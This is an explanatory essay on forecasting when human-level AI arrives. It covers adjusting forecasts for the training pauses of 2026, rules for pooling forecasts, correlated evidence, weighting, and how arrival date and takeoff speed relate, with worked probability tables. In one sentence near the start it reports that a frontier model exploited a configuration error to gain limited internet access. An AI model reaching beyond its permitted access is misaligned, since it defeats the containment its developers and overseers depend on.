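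For example, Lifland and colleagues gave a range in November with a midpoint of 50% for the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a substantial slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut that chance to 10%, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The 30% and the 10% are illustrative, and the pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far about what they should be.

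OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

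These pauses are too short to change most forecasts directly. Six weeks is about 6% of a two-year wait. The arrival date also depends on whichever company gets there first, so if a company three weeks ahead of its rivals pauses for six, it delays arrival by at most three weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in the essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

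The pauses matter more as evidence about whether longer ones will follow. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei now wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model to build the next. If AGI were four generations of models away, the law would delay it by at most 8 to 12 months.

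Some people doubt that the companies have slowed down much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training date or proof of the delay, and that the company kept releasing products. It accepts that the schedule probably slipped, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences.

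A slowdown of years would need much more than this. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe requires such a slowdown, which would probably take an international agreement because America's lead over China is too short. Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. On this evidence, delays of weeks or months seem much more likely than delays of years. Such short delays would matter for a forecast about 2027 but hardly at all for one about 2050.

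Forecasts without such a condition, including LEAP's, should already allow for slowdowns, so adjusting them in the same way would count slowdowns twice. But LEAP's panellists answered before these pauses, and some may have since changed their minds about how likely a slowdown is.

### Choosing a pooling rule

Once the forecasts refer to the same event, we need a rule for merging them. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by some year at 1%, 10% and 50%.

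- The average is 20%.
- The median is 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 9%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 0.104, which is a probability of 9%.

Averaging probabilities is right when the forecasts come from models with incompatible assumptions and one of the models is correct. If three models give probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%, and each has a one in three chance of being correct, the overall probability is the average, about 20%. Epoch AI averaged its five models for this reason. *Average probabilities, not log odds* extends the argument to people. In its example, one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a listener doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds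 gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasts from people who have each considered all the evidence they know, which is how Epoch AI used it. It also gives the same answer whether we pool forecasts before or after people update on new evidence. Suppose all three people learn something that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by that year as if it doesn't. Their forecasts rise to 3%, 25% and 75%. Averaging with equal weights gives 43% if we pool before the update and 34% if we pool after it. These two averages match only if we also give more weight to whoever found the news less surprising.

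However, the geometric mean gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. Few people could justify a forecast of one in a million over one of 1%, but if the most sceptical person makes that change, the result falls from 9% to 0.5%. A forecast of zero makes the result zero whatever the others think. The average barely changes in either case.

Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds can also give a period more probability than any of them did. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2030 and 90% by 2050, while another gives 10% and 20%. Both put 10% on the years between. The geometric mean of their odds gives 40% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, which puts 20% on those years. Averaging their probabilities gives 45% and 55%, which keeps the figure at 10%.

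The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless, as in a large survey, because a few absurd numbers can't move it far. But well-founded extreme answers can't move it far either. If the person who said 50% found proof that AGI was imminent and changed their answer to 99%, the median would stay at 10%.

Averaging seems the best default for AGI dates because forecasters mainly disagree about which picture of AI progress is right, and these pictures often exclude each other. For example, scaling up current methods either is or isn't enough to reach AGI. The geometric mean is more suitable when forecasters share a picture and differ only in their estimates.

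#### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

Sometimes the pooled forecast should be more confident than any of the individual ones. If three people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds, each will say 67%. Someone who knew all three pieces of evidence would double the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three had instead relied on the same report, the pooled forecast should still be 67%.

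Forecasters can imitate this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns 80% into 89% and 20% into 11%. This is justified only when people hold different evidence, and it should move the forecast away from the starting probability, which may be far from 50%. Suppose the base rate for AGI by some year is 5%, and three people with independent evidence have each raised it to 10%. Combining their evidence gives about 33%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would instead lower the forecast from 10% to 4%, even though all three people had found reasons to raise it.

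Extremizing, which raises the odds in a combined forecast to a power greater than 1, has little justification for AGI dates because forecasters share so much of their evidence. It would also narrow the range of dates. With a power of 1.5, the years at the 10% and 90% points would become the 4% and 96% points, implying much more certainty about timing than the forecasters had.

### Pooling whole distributions

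Combining only the medians discards most of what forecasters know about their own uncertainty. The three forecasters in section 8 had medians of 4, 13 and 40 years in 2023. We can illustrate pooling by replacing the curves they gave with simplified ones that keep their medians. In each, the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

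The equal mixture is the average of the three probabilities for each waiting time.

| AGI arrives within | Median of 4 years | Median of 13 years | Median of 40 years | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 17% | 2% | 26% |
| 10 years | 82% | 40% | 8% | 43% |
| 20 years | 95% | 67% | 24% | 62% |
| 40 years | 99% | 87% | 50% | 79% |

The mixture's median wait is about 13 years, and its 80% interval runs from about 2 to 76 years. Averaging the three medians gives 19 years, because the longest wait pulls up the average. That average also doesn't measure the spread.

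Averaging the ends of the intervals as well would not fix this. The three 10% points average about 5 years and the three 90% points about 68. That would suggest only a 10% chance of AGI within five years, while the mixture gives 26%. A reader who saw only the averages would not know that one of the three forecasters considered AGI within five years more likely than not.

A mixture includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, these two sources each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across all questions. If variation means variance, a range based on only one of them would be about 30% too narrow. The split is similar for the three simplified curves, where individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time and disagreement accounts for 47%.

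A mixture can have two peaks, for example one in 2028 and another in the 2040s, with a median between them that few forecasters consider likely. Reporting the chance of arrival in each of several periods is then better than reporting a single date.

### Why ten forecasts may be worth fewer than ten

Pooling helps because people make different mistakes, but forecasters who use the same data tend to make the same ones. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with each other, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent forecasts:

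n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is 1.8, and adding more forecasts could never raise it above 2. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates, since the errors aren't known yet, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

Biological anchors, for instance, appear three times in Epoch AI's review: as a model, as the basis of Cotra's judgment, and as one of the sources for Karnofsky's. Staff who trusted the model also tended to trust Cotra. Metaculus forecasters had probably read all three.

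METR's measurements now have a similar role. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Naam points out that other well-known charts of a coming takeoff often use the same data. He also argues that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. If he is right, all these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

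In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration gave February 2027. These dates are close together, but the methods mostly depend on METR's report or on information from Anthropic. If that report overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would move later.

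A burst of revisions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz argues that many people who moved their dates after the November report were catching up with what the companies had already said. If so, their revisions reflect slow updating more than new evidence about AI.

One solution is to group forecasts by their main evidence and pool each group before combining the groups. Suppose five forecasters who rely on METR each give a 60% chance that AI will surpass human abilities by some year, a survey gives 30% and a base-rate model gives 5%. Weighting all seven forecasts equally gives 48%, while weighting the three kinds of evidence equally gives 32%. The second figure isn't automatically better, because METR's data might deserve more weight than the other two together, but that weight should depend on the quality of the data rather than the number of forecasters who use them.

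Discussion also makes forecasts look more certain than they are. If three people who say 10%, 30% and 50% each move halfway to the group's average, they will say 20%, 30% and 40%. The average hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything about AI, but the range has halved. Forecasts that people write down before talking to each other give a better idea of how much they disagree.

### Choosing weights without a track record

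In most fields we could give more weight to forecasters who had been right before. No one has a track record on AGI dates, so we have to judge forecasters on shorter-term questions. To update the weights by Bayes' rule, we multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to sum to 100%. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. If the two groups had started with equal weights, this result would give the experts 79% and the superforecasters 21%.

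That is far too large a change. The rule assumes that whoever understood the mathematics result better also understands when AGI will come, which we don't know. Several questions about test scores also provide less evidence than they seem to, because one surprise about AI progress can affect all of them. Even forecasters with good recent records have missed badly. Todd did better than most on several measures, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it.

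Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, but they depend on which sources are included. Adding a second base-rate model, for example, would double the weight of base rates relative to the other sources. A source's record on short-run forecasts can justify a moderate change, such as giving it twice the weight of another, but a weight near zero needs a specific reason. The age of the superforecasters' 2022 answers is one such reason, though it doesn't justify discounting superforecasters in general.

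Trying different weights shows how much the combined forecast depends on them. In the three-person example, weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, with the most on the earliest forecaster, give a median of 8.5 years. Reversing them gives 19 years and lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 35% to 18%. Reporting both results is more honest than choosing one set of weights and giving a precise date.

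## Joining arrival date and speed in one view

The pooled forecasts in section 9 give dates for human-level AI but leave out how fast AI will improve afterwards. Adding a separate forecast of this takeoff speed isn't enough, because whatever makes AI arrive early may also affect how fast it then improves.

The clearest example is AI that helps with research, which shortens both the wait for the arrival date and the later step to superintelligence. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023), covered in section 6, estimates that AI's own contribution shortens the step from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them by a factor of about 2.5. A forecaster who doubts that AI can speed up research should therefore expect both a later arrival and a slower takeoff.

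The definition of human-level AI matters too, because it determines both the arrival date and when takeoff begins. Suppose AI can do half of all office jobs in 2028, matches top experts at every cognitive task in 2032 and becomes superintelligent in 2033. Forecasters who agree on all these dates will report a 2028 arrival and a five-year takeoff if they call the first system AGI, but a 2032 arrival and a one-year takeoff if they reserve the term for the second. Cotra suggests in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker version of it in mind, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

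The end of takeoff is just as hard to define. Cotra prefers to measure speed by physical technology, such as batteries and robots, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year. AI that became far more intelligent than people within months, but had no laboratories or factories, would have a fast takeoff by most definitions but a slow start by hers.

### Which dates go with which speeds

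The main reason to expect early arrival and fast takeoff together is that both are more likely if AI is easy to improve. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, and he gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in under a year. If AGI needed 100,000 times less computation, he would raise that chance to about 40%. The fastest takeoffs in his model also depend on developers suddenly using a much larger share of the world's chips, which is possible only if their share is still small.

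Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that AI will probably automate the quickest feedback loops first. The software loop is the quickest, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software, and a late one more on chip production. Forethought compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and expects progress afterwards to be slower with each later date, though it calls the work a rough research note.

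Early arrival could also lead to a slow takeoff. If chips run short around 2028, as some forecasters expect, the first human-level systems would have little spare computing power for experiments. Uneven abilities could have the same effect, because AI might do most office jobs through memory and tirelessness but lack the judgment that research needs. Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but that the methods used to automate those tasks brought nobody close to automating the rest.

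If AI arrives late because every improvement is hard to find, takeoff will probably be slow for the same reason. But if one missing idea causes the delay, such as a way for AI to keep learning on the job, the supply of chips will keep growing while researchers look for it. Whoever found it could then immediately run an enormous number of copies of the resulting AI. Davidson estimated that if nobody could train AGI before about 2035, there would be enough computing power by then to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing AI. The spare capacity might also make weaker AI more useful, and he thought this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years.

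Another argument seems to contradict the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. According to the forum post *Conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a gradual takeoff means AGI arrives earlier if its difficulty stays the same, because useful early versions help with research and attract money. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter without changing the difficulty of AGI delays AGI by three years.

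Readers of the post objected that the result depends on which date we hold fixed. If we instead fix the date when AI is halfway to AGI, a gradual path from there takes longer, so AGI arrives later. The extra money would also make no difference if researchers already had as much as they could use.

The two arguments are compatible. For any given difficulty of building AGI, earlier arrival goes with a more gradual takeoff, but if AGI is easy to build, it tends to arrive early and take off fast. Forecasters are very unsure how hard AGI is to build, so the link between early arrival and fast takeoff is probably stronger overall. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both expect this link.

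Arrival date and speed are only partly linked, because some causes matter mainly after arrival. Lifland compared his inputs with Kokotajlo's for the AI Futures Project and found that the rate at which AI's research taste improves was by far the most important one for takeoff. Changing only this input from Kokotajlo's value to his own lengthened the time from the automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill. It therefore uses its model to forecast arrival but not takeoff, which could be faster than the model implies if AI develops superhuman taste.

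### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. A fast takeoff means that superintelligence follows within two years of human-level AI.

| Arrival | Chance of this arrival period | Chance of a fast takeoff in this case | Chance of both | Chance of both if date and speed were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 9.6% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9.6% |
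| Later or never | 40% | 20% | 8% | 12.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 32% | 32% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the chance of that arrival date and a fast takeoff together, and adding up the results gives a 32% chance of a fast takeoff overall. If speed didn't depend on the date, the chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff would be 0.3 × 0.32, or 9.6%. The link between them raises it to 15%, more than 1.5 times as high.

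Someone who knew only the totals, 30% for early arrival and 32% for fast takeoff, couldn't work out the 15% chance of both. It could be anything from 0%, if every fast takeoff came after 2030, to 30%, if every early arrival led to a fast takeoff. Readers can therefore learn very little from two separate forecasts about the combination that would leave people the least time to prepare.

The table also shows that if a fast takeoff happens, there is a 47% chance (15/32) that it follows an arrival by 2030, compared with 30% for arrivals overall. A government that worries mainly about fast takeoffs should therefore pay more attention to the next few years than the arrival forecast alone would suggest.

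If 2030 ends without human-level AI, the first row no longer applies, and the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 32% to 17/70, or 24%, even if nobody has learned anything else about takeoff.

The last row of the table includes the chance that AI never arrives, in which case it can't take off. This lowers the row's chance of a fast takeoff to 20%. If AI has a 10% chance of never arriving, it has a 30% chance of arriving late, and the chance of a fast takeoff given late arrival is 8/30, or 27%.

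### Why the median dates don't add up

Adding the median takeoff time to the median arrival date of human-level AI can give the wrong median date for superintelligence. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 20 years away, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 3 or 10 years later, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. The medians are 5 and 3, which add up to 8 years, but the median of the nine equally likely totals is 12 years.

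If the two delays are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15, 21, 23 and 30 years. The median total is 12 years, four more than the sum of the two delays' medians. A long delay at either stage makes the total long, however short the other delay is, because no delay can be less than zero.

The answer changes if the shortest wait always goes with the fastest takeoff, and the longest with the slowest. Then the only possible totals are 3, 8 and 30 years, and the median is 8 after all. So even a forecaster who wants a single date for superintelligence needs a view on how closely arrival date and takeoff speed are linked.

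Subtracting medians causes the same problem. Greenblatt forecasts when a leading company would be better off dismissing all its AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, and when AI will match top experts at virtually all tasks. His medians for these two events are about 3.5 years apart. But if the first event happens before 2035, his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. Some of the difference arises because that condition excludes late arrivals, which he expects to go with slow takeoffs.

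### Scott Alexander's estimates

In June, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, published an unusually complete set of estimates in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026). He gives separate estimates for the arrival of AGI, two levels of superintelligence, and the spread of AI through the economy.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
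| From AGI to AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| From AGI to AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| From AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |

Alexander expects AI to go from expert to genius quickly because in chess and Go it took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. To estimate how long AI will take to spread through the economy, he starts from personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. He halves that because AI has spread faster so far. Almost all the probability he gives to a delay of more than ten years comes from regulation.

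The median takeoff time is 4 years under one definition of superintelligence and 10 under the other, which is harder to meet. The scenario he considers most likely has earlier dates than his medians, but this is not a contradiction, as section 1 explained. In that scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, and by the late 2030s AI does more than half of knowledge work and meets the harder definition of superintelligence.

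Alexander concludes that AI reaches genius level before it spreads through the economy in most of the futures he expects, because his median for the first (4 years) is shorter than his median for the second (10 years). Medians alone can't show this. For example, if genius-level AI took 1, 4 and 20 years in three equally likely futures, and the spread took 6 months, 10 years and 15 years, the medians would still be 4 and 10 years, but genius-level AI would come first in only one of the three. His other estimates do support the conclusion. If the two delays are independent and we draw straight lines between the points he gives, genius-level AI comes first roughly 60% to 70% of the time.

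Alexander doesn't say how takeoff speed depends on the arrival date. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that genius-level AI follows within a year. The chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, and would be about 6% if they were independent. His reasons suggest a higher figure, because he expects AI's help with research to bring AGI forward and shorten the next step, and chip shortages to delay both. His median date for genius-level AI also depends on the link between arrival date and speed. It would be 2038, the sum of his medians, if the link were perfect, and about 2044 if there were no link, according to a rough calculation from the same straight lines.

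Alexander's timing estimates also assume no international pause or nuclear war, so 2034 is not his unconditional median. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop, and he thinks such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years. Part of that 40% covers pauses after AGI, so we can't apply all of it to his AGI dates. If, for example, a pause before AGI had a 20% chance and would delay AGI beyond 2045, the chance of AGI by 2034 would fall from 50% to 40%, and the median would move to about 2040. He also thinks a pause is more likely if AI takes longer to arrive, which would make the late dates even later.

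### Updating both at once

New evidence should change the whole table from the worked example, including the chances of a fast takeoff. Bayes' rule applies as in section 9, with a separate multiplier for each combination of date and speed. Only surprising evidence should change the forecast much, so someone who already assumed that the time horizon would double every four months learns little from seeing it happen.

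This table shows the effect of three possible observations, using invented but plausible multipliers.

| | Before | Longer time horizon than expected | Measured research speed-up | Stalled trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2030 | 30% | 47% | 52% | 14% |
| Arrival from 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Later or never | 40% | 21% | 18% | 57% |
| Fast takeoff, whatever the date | 32% | 37% | 54% | 27% |
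| Arrival by 2030 and fast takeoff | 15% | 24% | 34% | 7% |

#### A longer time horizon

The calculation assumes that an unexpectedly long time horizon is three times as likely if AI arrives by 2030 as if it arrives after 2040 or never, and twice as likely if it arrives from 2031 to 2040. It keeps the chance of a fast takeoff within each period the same. Observing such a horizon raises the overall chance of a fast takeoff from 32% to 37%, because it shifts probability toward the period when fast takeoffs are most likely.

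Greenblatt's revision early in 2026 shows why forecasts of arrival date and speed can change differently. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long, so he moved his dates earlier. He also thought that AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. Since research taste matters so much for takeoff, a long horizon on easily checked software is better evidence about the arrival date than about how fast AI will advance afterwards.

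The multipliers should be closer to 1 for people who, like Erdil in section 3, doubt that high test scores mean AGI is near.

#### A measured research speed-up

If AI is found to speed up research more than expected, the forecasts of both arrival date and takeoff speed should change. The table uses the same multipliers for the dates and assumes that the finding is also twice as likely if takeoff will be fast. The chance of a fast takeoff rises to 54%, and the chance of an early arrival followed by a fast takeoff more than doubles.

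A single measurement, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, doesn't justify doubling, because it can't rule out the kind of one-off improvement described in section 7. Greenblatt also warns against counting the speed-up twice, since a forecast may already assume that progress accelerates as AI gets closer to automating research. Combining the speed-up with a longer time horizon could also double count, because both may come from the same new models.

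#### A stalled trend

The last column assumes that, compared with AI arriving by 2030, a stall is twice as likely if AI arrives from 2031 to 2040 and three times as likely if it arrives later or never. Most of the probability moves to the last row. The effect on takeoff speed depends on why progress stalled, so a forecaster needs to look for the cause before changing that part of the view.

If chips are scarce, the shortage could slow takeoff as well as delay arrival. Cutting the chance of a fast takeoff by a third in every row would lower the overall chance from 27% to 18%. If AI lacks an important ability while the supply of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could draw on far more computing power. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff in the last row from 20% to 35% would bring the overall chance to 36%, higher than before the stall. If scores have levelled off only because the tests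 have run out of hard questions, the forecasts for arrival date and takeoff speed should both stay the same.
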